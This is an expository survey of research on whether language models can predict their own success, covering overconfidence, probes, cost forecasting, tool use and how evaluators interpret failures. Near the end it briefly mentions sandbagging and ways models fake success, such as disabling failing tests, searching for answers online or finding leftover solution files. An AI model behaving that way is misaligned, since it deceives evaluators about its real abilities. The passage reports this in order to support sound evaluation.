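Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would not. Within the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were not consistently better forecasters. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and discrimination seemed to improve. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

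### Solving the task while predicting

Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero in this experiment and the one with contracts because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before estimating its chance of success. The estimate would then be a measure of confidence in a finished answer, not a forecast, and telling the model not to solve the task doesn't reliably prevent this.

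A model's stated confidence can be a much better guide to its success after it has solved a problem than before. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the two and finds that, in mathematics, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.79. A researcher who let Sonnet reason before stating its confidence could easily mistake the ability to check an answer for the ability to predict success. The gains were modest for factual recall, probably because such questions leave little to work out.

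The models also had no reasoning budget for their attempts, so the self-fact is the chance of writing a correct program in one attempt without reasoning first. For the invented problem, that chance is 0.02, compared with 0.30 with written reasoning. These results therefore don't show how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 would forecast its success on attempts where it can reason first.

In the test with 1,140 tasks, models were asked about "a single attempt" but weren't told that reasoning would be off. A reasoning model might therefore have estimated its chances with reasoning on, which would make it look overconfident. That can't be the whole explanation, because models without a reasoning mode were overconfident too.

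Ezra and colleagues left reasoning on in the Self-Execution Benchmark. They gave models 250 groups of four multiple-choice questions and asked them to sort each group from easiest to hardest for themselves. The true order put questions the model answered correctly before those it got wrong, and ranked the questions within each set by how many tokens the model used. The score was the share of pairs in the right order, so guessing would get 50 per cent. Larger models scored around 70 per cent and smaller ones around 60. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3 per cent, no better than the 68.7 per cent of four comparable models without reasoning.

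This is weak evidence that working out the answers doesn't help a model judge difficulty, because the benchmark mostly tests whether models can predict how much they will write rather than whether they will succeed. The reasoning models answered 88.2 per cent of the questions correctly, so in about four fifths of random pairs both answers were right or both were wrong. In those pairs, the order depended only on length.

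### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues used the contracts experiment to test whether models learn from failure. They ran 512 sequences. Each sequence had nine of the one-dollar contracts described earlier, with one programming task per contract. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it did the task and found out whether it had succeeded. All of this stayed in its context, and the researchers prompted it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

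The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

The models differed in how they responded to failure. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little but became much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, the right proportion. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models still forecast an average success rate above 50 per cent after failing about half the time.

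Discrimination improved only slightly in most models, and it got worse in several smaller ones. It may seem odd that profits could rise without much better discrimination. If a model accepts a share a of the contracts it can fulfil and a share b of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

(a − b) / 2 dollars.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model accepts 96 per cent of the contracts it can fulfil and 85 per cent of the others, and earns about 5 cents per contract. If it instead accepts 65 and 35 per cent, it earns 15 cents. Both pairs of figures are consistent with an AUROC of about 0.7, so the model could earn more by accepting fewer contracts, without getting better at distinguishing those it can fulfil from those it can't.

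Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models made sensible use of their own forecasts. They looked for a cut-off probability above which a model accepts and below which it declines, and let the cut-off depend on how much money the model had made so far. Such cut-offs matched nearly all the decisions. They also show how a model weighs gains against losses. Let u(w) be the value that a model's choices imply for having w dollars. At the cut-off p, accepting and declining are equally good, so

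p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

Only relative values matter, so u(0) can be set to 0 and u(1) to 1. If the cut-off with no money is 0.7, for example, then u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar would count about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. The measured cut-offs implied that every model was averse to risk and preferred more money to less.

The decisions were roughly rational given the stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high. A model with a cut-off of 0.7 that forecasts 0.8 for nearly every contract will accept nearly all of them, and half of those it accepts will lose money.

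This evidence of rationality is weaker than it looks, because the required reply format made the model state its probability before answering "yes" or "no". The close match between the two may partly reflect a tendency not to contradict what it has just written.

### Choices without stated probabilities

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids this problem by never asking for a probability. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a difficult question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the team tries to get as many right as possible. The model first sees how the teammate did on other questions. If it can judge its own chances, it should keep the questions it is likely to get right and delegate the rest. Ackerman checks these choices against whether the model got each question right in an earlier test.

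A model could also do well by delegating whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the subject, the length of the question and human ratings where available. For models that reveal their token probabilities, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining link between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was weak, with a partial correlation that never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions (1 would be a perfect link). Many models still showed a statistically significant effect, and newer models generally did better.

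This may understate what the models can detect about themselves. Some hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, so their choices revealed little about their confidence. The measure of correctness was also unstable, because when models chose to answer a question, their answer differed from the one they gave in the earlier test nearly 30 per cent of the time. When Ackerman instead compared the models' choices with how evenly they had spread their probability over the answer options, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. So some models' choices do reflect their uncertainty, but that uncertainty only moderately predicts whether they are right.

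*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o. The probabilities the model gave to its answers in one phase predicted when it would decline to answer in another, and were better predictors than question difficulty.

Ackerman's other game, the Second Chance Game, tests the separate ability to tell what one would answer. The model sees a question again, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to give a different one without seeing the old answer. Some recent models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that their reply had been lost, but the effect was modest.

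### Forecasts for longer tasks

Longer tasks can avoid the problem of a model solving the task while predicting whether it will succeed, because an agent can't repair a large program it hasn't yet read. Barkan and colleagues could therefore leave reasoning on for some models when they used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs and other issues from real software projects. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models up to 70 tool calls per task and asked each model to estimate, after every call, its chance of eventually succeeding. They told the models in the prompt that the estimates would be judged, not the repair.

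Most models' forecasts did not improve as the work went on, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discrimination was significantly better after the task than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first and then fell, because they quickly became confident about tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence in the others slowly caught up. Reasoning models did no better than the rest, and some did worse.

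Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before each attempt, an agent built on the same model forecast whether the attempt would succeed. This agent could read the project's files and history but could not change anything or run code. In a separate condition, an agent saw the finished repair and estimated whether it was correct.

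| Model | Success rate | Average forecast before the attempt | AUROC before | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 |

The paper's abstract cites agents that succeed 22 per cent of the time but predict 77 per cent. Those figures are for Gemini judging finished work. Gemini's forecasts were worse, averaging 99 per cent, so they could differ little from one task to another.

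All three models had slightly better discrimination before the attempt than after it, perhaps because even a wrong repair can raise a model's confidence if it looks plausible. But with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, and even Claude's 0.64 could be due to chance.

Calibration can improve without any gain in discrimination, as shown by the estimates Kaddour and colleagues collected while Claude worked. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, which was closer to the true rate of 27 per cent. But it fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed, and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

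Models can also be overconfident during long tasks outside programming. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that on difficult web searches, Qwen3.5-122B's average confidence fell from 77 per cent at the halfway point to 65 per cent at the end, but it succeeded in only 31 per cent of cases.

Training can reduce such errors. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small Qwen2.5 agent for stating probabilities close to the eventual outcome while it worked through simulated household tasks. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. After training, the agent could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to predict which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Before work begins, no forecast can distinguish between those attempts because they all start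 from the same position, so the best forecast for each is the success rate, p.

### Results from late 2026

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested more recent models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server. Each model forecast its chance of success from the task description alone. Each model also attempted every task 32 times, which gave an unusually good estimate of its actual success rate.

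The table below compares GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models whose weights are public, with two small models. Figures are in percentages and percentage points. The last column shows how overconfident a model would be if it always forecast certain success, which is 100 minus its success rate.

| Test | Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Largest possible overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
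| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | 13 | 27 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 22 | 45 |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 38 | 58 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62.3 | 15 | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 31.5 | 24 | 69 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 41 | 78 |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are worse at predicting their own success. This is clearly true of Qwen3.5-9B, which predicted an 88 per cent chance of success on a task that it failed all 32 times. GLM-5.2 made the same forecast for that task and solved it 26 times. The comparison with Tmax-9B is less clear, because a model that succeeds more often has less room to be overconfident. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B were both about half as overconfident as their success rates allowed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B was less overconfident than GLM-5.2 relative to that maximum. Much of GLM-5.2's advantage over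 Tmax-9B may come from being better at the tasks rather than from predicting its success more accurately.

The Brier score, or squared error, also shows how much overconfidence worsens the forecasts. GLM-5.2's error was 0.21 on TBLite. Forecasting its average success rate, 73 per cent, for every task would have given an error of 0.20 or less. Both small models, and all three models in Kaddour and colleagues' forecasts, also did worse than a constant forecast of their own average success rate. The models' forecasts contain some information about individual tasks, but overconfidence adds more error than that information removes.

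*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found an exception to the overconfidence. Agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then guessed their scores on hidden tests, so these were estimates made after the work rather than forecasts. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently guessed too high, giving itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than ten points.

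Opus 5 scored 96.8 per cent overall, which left little room to guess too high, so this doesn't show that it is better at predicting its own success. On one program where both models did badly, each predicted about 70 per cent, but the true scores were 7 and 14.5 per cent. Both models seem to have detected a problem but underestimated how serious it was.

None of these studies measures how well Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra forecast their success. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked both models to forecast how long tasks would take, and most of those forecasts were too high. The 2026 evidence shows that overconfidence persists in several capable models, but it doesn't establish how well the most capable ones predict what they can solve.

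### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is hard

A good forecast may reflect a sense of which tasks are hard for any model instead of self-knowledge. The contract experiment can't separate these explanations, because Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that every model they had tested could solve and 193 that every one had failed. A model could have earned the maximum profit by predicting which tasks are hard for models in general, without any information specific to itself.

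Blandfort and Pawar used several controls for this in *Strangers to Themselves*. Most of their evaluations concern behaviour, such as lying under pressure, but in the one on capability, each model saw exam questions grouped by subject and predicted its own accuracy. These are the average correlations between various predictors and a model's measured accuracy across subjects:

| Predictor | Correlation |
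|---|---|
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.43 |
| The model's predictions about capable AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured accuracy, averaged | 0.83 |

Asking a model about "you" instead of AI agents in general made almost no difference. Other models' predictions did better than a model's own, but they were averaged, which smooths out individual errors. Across all nine evaluations, a model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not clearly better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour.

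Models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, so the capability evaluation had little room to detect self-knowledge, and its failure to find it is weak evidence that models lack it. The evaluations of behaviour had much more room and gave similar results, but knowing how one behaves may differ from knowing what one can solve. Asking about "you" made answers more flattering in both kinds of evaluation and raised predictions of accuracy, which may be one source of overconfidence.

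In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two models of similar size, to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 per cent, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own success. But Llama answered about 78 per cent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. These figures therefore don't show that either model learnt much about which questions Llama would fail.

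When two models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, a model's small advantage in predicting its own success is hard to detect, because signs of one model's success also predict the other's fairly well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of small models both succeeded or both failed on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems. Its researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from either its own internal activity or another model's, recorded as the question was read. On full sets of questions, using the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. On questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, it gave a small but consistent advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

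The difference makes sense because remembering a fact depends on the model's training, and signs of successful recall may appear as it reads the question. Completing a long calculation depends partly on steps the model hasn't yet taken. The factual result shows that signs of recall exist inside the model, but not that the model uses them when someone asks "can you solve this?"

A stronger test would use tasks on which models differ. BigCodeBench has 676 such tasks out of 1,140, each solved by at least one of the models Barkan and colleagues used to choose the contracts and failed by at least one other. If a model predicted its own results on those tasks better than other models predicted them, a general sense of task difficulty would be a much less likely explanation.

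## Do models know how their chances change with help, thinking time and attempts?

For the invented problem, a perfect forecast would be 2 per cent if the model had to answer at once, 30 per cent with written reasoning and 70 per cent with Python. A forecast based only on how hard the problem looks would be the same in all three settings, so it would be wrong in at least two. A model that forecasts this way could still do well in most of the tests described so far, because they gave every problem the same conditions. To test whether a model adjusts its forecasts to the conditions, researchers have to give it the same problem under different ones.

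### Articles and hints

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of whether a model's estimate of its chance of answering correctly changes when it is given help. The estimates came from an extra output they had added to their models and trained on questions without any supporting material. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave an estimate of 18 per cent. The estimate rose to 78 per cent when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across trivia questions, a relevant article raised the average estimate, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

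The estimate therefore moved in the right direction. We can't tell whether it moved far enough, because the researchers report how the estimates changed but not how often the model succeeded with the article. If the model nearly always found the answer in the article, 78 per cent was too low.

They also added hints to school mathematics problems. A good hint was a worked solution, cut off at different points, and the model's estimate of its chances generally rose as it saw more of the solution. The partial hints are more informative than the complete one, which contains the final answer, so a high estimate there predicts only that the model can copy it.

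Bad hints, which were pieces of the model's own reasoning that had led to wrong answers, produced lower estimates than good hints but still partly misled the model. Hints meant for a different problem lowered the estimate. Failed reasoning in the prompt can make a model solve fewer problems, as it did with GPT-4o. If it had the same effect on Kadavath and colleagues' model, any rise in the model's estimate after a bad hint was in the wrong direction.

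All these estimates came from the trained output, not from anything the model wrote. A person who asks a model whether it can solve a problem sees only its written answer, which may be less accurate than an estimate that a classifier extracts from the model's internal activity.

### Predicting success before the first word

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses simple classifiers called linear probes. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number in a list by a learned weight and adds up the results. The researchers apply it at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and train it on problems where they already know how the model did.

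They define the success rate s(π, q) as the chance that a model answers question q correctly when it samples its response under π, the decoding policy, which is how the model produces its answers. This is the single-attempt success rate, p, written to show that it depends on the conditions. They also train probes to predict whether a majority vote over five responses will be right.

One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI with three reasoning levels. From the low to the high level, the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes success harder to predict from the model's internal activity.

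However, the accuracies are for MATH, a set of competition problems, while the AUROCs are averages over three sets. The table lists the three sets separately and adds a fourth, AMC, from an American school competition.

| Problem set | Problems in the test | Accuracy, low | Accuracy, high | AUROC, low | AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% | 92.0% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% | 94.4% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
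| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% | 93.3% | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3% | 83.7% | 0.79 | 0.69 |

On MATH, the probe did not get worse. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025. The model failed only two of those 30 problems at the high level, so the AUROC there depends entirely on where the probe happened to rank those two.

The same two problems explain an apparent recovery at the high level. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns, raised the average AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76. The researchers suggest that the information is still there in a form that a linear probe can't detect. But the network did better only on AIME, where its AUROC was 0.86, and did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K. On AMC, where the task was to predict the success rate itself, the network's predictions had a rank correlation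 of 0.11 with the measured rates at the high level, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

AMC provides the best evidence of a real decline, since it has thousands of problems and plenty of failures, but some of that decline may still be measurement noise. The researchers sampled only five responses per problem from GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50 from some smaller models. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 0.80, all five responses will be correct about a third of the time. If the rate is 0.95, this will happen about three quarters of the time. When more reasoning pushes most success rates close to 1, five samples are too few to distinguish many of the problems.

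Results from a predictor that used only the words of the question support this explanation. Between the low and high levels, its correlation with the measured success rates on AMC fell from 0.42 to 0.25, while the linear probe's fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The word-based predictor doesn't use the model's activity, so a change in that activity can't explain its decline. The success rates must have become harder to predict, either because of noise or because the remaining failures depended less on the kind of problem.

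Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to choose, for each MATH problem, among the three reasoning levels and two other models. This matched the accuracy of the high level at about 70 per cent lower cost. But they trained a separate probe on each level's results, so the experiment shows that a classifier can learn the model's chances under each condition, not that the model has a single sense of its chances that adjusts when the condition changes.

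If a model judged its chances by how hard people find a problem, its estimates would get worse as it reasoned more. At higher reasoning levels, GPT-OSS-20B solved many problems that students find hard, and the probe's predictions of difficulty matched human difficulty less closely. The model still wrote the most on the problems that people find hardest, including ones it solved reliably.

### From one attempt to many

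A forecast for one attempt also gives a forecast for k independent attempts, through the formula for pass@k. Yang and colleagues, who introduced capability calibration (judging a forecast against the success rate), tested this on 500 problems from MATH. They trained linear probes to predict each model's single-attempt success rate and used the predictions to estimate pass@k. For comparison, they made the same estimate from a perfect label for one sampled answer, which is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. These are the average squared errors:

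| Model | 1 attempt, label | 1 attempt, probe | 64 attempts, label | 64 attempts, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.154 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.003 |

The probe's advantage grows with the number of attempts because a label of 0 implies that the model will never succeed. If p is 0.30, the label is 0 seven times in ten, and it then predicts no success in 64 attempts even though success is almost certain. A probe that estimates this p as 0.10 is much too low for a single attempt, but its estimate still gives a 0.999 chance of at least one success in 64 attempts.

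That also makes the label easy to beat at large k. Any forecast that isn't close to zero will be nearly right for a problem the model sometimes solves, so a fairer baseline would use the model's average success rate for every problem. The hard cases are problems with a tiny p. With 64 attempts, a p of 0.001 gives a 6 per cent chance of success and a p of 0.02 gives 73 per cent, though the two are almost indistinguishable from a single attempt.

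Yang and colleagues also used forecasts to decide how to share a fixed number of attempts among many problems. If a problem already has k attempts, one more raises its chance of being solved by

p(1 − p)^k,

which is the chance that the first k all fail and the next succeeds. A second attempt is therefore worth 0.09 if p is 0.90, 0.21 if p is 0.30, and 0.02 if p is 0.02. The extra attempts should go first to problems with middling success rates. Sharing them out according to the probe's forecasts solved more problems than giving every problem the same number.

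For gpt-oss-20b on these problems, the probabilities the model stated in words worked about as well as the probe. They were closer to its true success rates than the probe's predictions were on five of seven sets of questions. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so it may have worked on the problems before replying. For the other two models, the stated probabilities were less accurate than the probe's predictions on all seven sets, often much less.

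In these experiments, the models or probes supplied only the success rate for a single attempt, and the researchers used it to calculate the chance of success over repeated attempts. A model might estimate the single-attempt rate well and still underestimate how much 64 attempts would help.

### How much effort will it take?

A model that understands how its chances depend on its budget should also have some idea of how much budget a task needs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked coding agents to forecast their own token use before they tried to fix problems in real software. The forecasts correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most, and every model systematically underestimated how many tokens it would use.

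Token use varies too much for any forecast to have been very accurate. When an agent attempted the same task four times, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and some runs on the same task differed by a factor of 30. The agents also tended to use more tokens on the tasks that every model failed than on those that every model solved, so they were not good at giving up on tasks they were failing.

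An agent might forecast better once it has started a task. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded complete runs, then replayed each one to the same model step by step. At each step, the model had to either give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible within the budget. These resources were tokens, except in the warehouse task, where they were money, time and storage space.

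In all 20 combinations of model and task type, ranges that missed the true cost were more often too low than too high. Even in successful runs, the best result was Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the warehouse task, where 50.2 per cent of its ranges contained the true cost. Models that were better at a task did not always forecast better. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 forecast its own costs better.

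Models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Some of these judgements may have been reasonable, since a run that failed could have had a fair chance of success at that point. Still, stopping each run when the model first declared the task impossible would have saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

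Lin and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on the puzzles. Its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5 to about 90 per cent, and they infer that the ability was already there. But training may only have taught it how often such runs fail. Its predicted cost ranges improved less, and after further training they contained the true cost 47 per cent of the time. Models trained on one type of task and tested on another kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score, so most of what they had learnt was specific to the task.

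### Six problems, one budget

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, made problems compete for a budget. Each contest had six problems of mixed difficulty, and the model could divide a single allowance among them as it liked. The allowance was either 20 or 80 per cent of what the model would normally use. The researchers also ran the model on each problem alone, five times at each of several budgets. From these results they calculated which division of the allowance would have produced the most correct answers, and expressed the shortfall as

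gap ratio = (best division's score − model's own score) / best division's score.

With the smaller allowance and no tools, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.34 mathematics problems out of six. The best division would have solved 3.94, a gap ratio of 41 per cent. The researchers made 72 such comparisons with six leading models, and the best division did better in 71 and tied in one. The gap ratios ranged from zero, for Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematics with tools, to 82 per cent, for GPT-5.5 on abstract reasoning without tools.

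These gaps overstate how much better a model could have done. The best division relies on results that nobody knows in advance, and with only five runs at each budget, it tends to favour problems on which the model was lucky. An equal split, which doesn't require knowing the results, beat the model's own division for three or four of the six models with the larger allowance and no tools (the paper gives both figures). But this comparison is generous to the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within a sixth of the allowance.

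The effect of problem order is cleaner evidence that models allocate their output badly. The problems came in random order, so position should have made no difference. But without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, under both allowances. Under the smaller allowance, models used between 20.5 and 52.9 per cent of their output on the first problem, when an equal share would be 16.7 per cent.

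Poor self-knowledge is only one possible cause, since a model might correctly predict which problems it can solve but misjudge how much it has written. In the tests with tools, the software showed the agent its remaining allowance, and the gap ratio was smaller than without tools in 27 of 36 comparisons. Having the agents look briefly at all six problems before working longer on any of them raised the programming scores of all three models tested, but lowered the mathematics scores of two. A brief look at a programming problem can include running a test, which gives much better evidence of a model's chances than a first look at a mathematics problem.

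### When does a tool help?

To use tools well, a model has to judge whether it needs help and whether the tool will provide it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the first judgement in four small models. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted the model as needing a tool for that question unless all ten answers were right. They then offered the model a calculator for arithmetic questions, or a search engine for factual ones, and recorded whether the model used the tool.

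The models' choices disagreed with this measure of need on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the factual questions. Not all of these disagreements were mistakes. Qwen3-8B often used the calculator for sums it had got right ten times out of ten, which is a sensible precaution if using the calculator has no downside. Llama-3.2-3B made the more serious error of answering without the calculator on 1,559 of the 4,000 arithmetic problems that it had failed at least once.

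The researchers also asked each model whether it needed a tool, yes or no, and compared its replies with the predictions of linear probes. They measured how well each agreed with actual need, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On arithmetic, the models' replies scored between 0.07 and 0.23, while the probes scored above 0.4 across many layers in most of the models. Both scored lower on the factual questions, where Llama-3.1-8B always replied that it didn't need to search. When the researchers used a probe to force or block Qwen3-8B's calculator calls, the share of arithmetic problems where the calculator was wrongly used or skipped fell from 42 to 9 per cent.

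Cheng, Fan and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, because most of the wrong choices occurred where the probe had correctly identified whether the model needed the tool. But the probe is trained on measured results, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model believes anything about its need. In arithmetic, the probe might mainly detect that an expression is long or contains large numbers, which an outsider could also see. The researchers changed the models' tool use by altering the activity linked to making a call, but they didn't do the same for the activity linked to need, and they acknowledge that the evidence there is only correlational.

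Asking the question also changed what the models did. After Qwen3-8B answered whether it needed a calculator, its decision on whether to use one differed from its earlier decision on 49 per cent of the arithmetic problems, and nearly always matched its answer. Asking a model "can you solve this?" before giving it the problem may therefore change the attempt that the answer is about.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's need for a tool from the tool's benefit, defined as the score with the tool minus the score without it. A model can need a tool and still not benefit from it. Llama-3.2-3B badly needed help with word problems that contained large numbers, but it used the calculator so poorly that its score fell. When the model could choose when to use the calculator, it did so on 97 per cent of the problems and scored 2 per cent, compared with 14 per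 cent when the researchers limited calculator use to a fifth of the problems.

Stronger models also choose imperfectly. In a test of describing people, places and other things mentioned in real chats, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched for 32 per cent of the items and scored 0.85, the same as without search. Picking the better result for each item afterwards would have given 0.94, but some of that gain is luck. When scores vary by chance, taking the higher of two raises the average even if searching makes no difference.

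As in the other study, classifiers that read the models' activity usually predicted need better than the models' own statements did, but they could not reliably predict benefit. Wu and colleagues point out that need depends only on the model and the task, whereas benefit also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. Models sometimes misjudge even obvious cases. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when all the available tools were irrelevant, leading models avoided using them only 80.2 per cent of the time on average.

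In the invented problem, the model could tell that it needs help just by recognizing that its 0.30 chance of success is poor. To forecast a 0.70 chance with Python, it would also have to judge whether it could write a program that solves the problem, which it may not know until it has run one.

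## What follows when a model fails, or says that it cannot?

All these studies judge a model's statements about itself against its results, which assumes that the results show what the model can do. A success usually does, but a failure may come from bad luck, a poor prompt, a refusal or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) instead of a lack of ability. Even a model that said "I can't" beforehand may have the ability, because the statement and the failure may have the same cause.

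### Why one success outweighs one failure

Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot solve some problem under the best conditions, and gives it one attempt under ordinary ones. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a model with the ability succeeds in such an attempt 30 per cent of the time, while a model without it hits on the right answer 1 per cent of the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that the model has the ability:

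after a success: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01) = 0.97

after a failure: 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.99) = 0.41

The success leaves little doubt that the model is able, while the failure only lowers the probability that it is able from 50 to 41 per cent. To make failures more informative, the evaluator has to give an able model a better chance of succeeding. If better prompts and tools raise its success rate from 0.30 to 0.95, a failure lowers the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or about 5 per cent.

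Repeated attempts also help because they put an upper limit on the success rate, but that limit applies only under the conditions of the test. A model that misreads an instruction or refuses a task may do so every time, in which case a hundred failures are little more evidence than one that it can't do the task.

The argument also depends on the 1 per cent figure being that low, and it is higher if the model can guess or cheat. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists ways in which models score without solving the task. They search for the answers online, disable tests that their program fails, or find solution files left in the test environment. So evaluators have to check successes too, but the record of the run usually contains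 traces of a fake success, while it contains no trace of an ability that the model never used.

### Sorting the failures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published guidelines on which failures to count against a model. They are part of a collection that METR labels version 0.1 and describes as an early working draft. Even so, the International Network referred people evaluating agents to METR's example protocol in 2026.

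Under the guidelines, evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it room to reason, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. Then they study the remaining failures on a set of practice tasks and ask how easily each could be fixed:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fix it, even in the final test, or count the run as a success |
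| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but let it stand in the final test |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it in either way |

They repeat this until they have dealt with all the main kinds of failure, including spurious ones. They can also stop after dealing with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing.

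A model's failure is probably spurious if an attentive non-specialist could spot and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit, which a little training should fix. If it sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates the difficulty, the problem is probably poor judgement, which is harder to fix.

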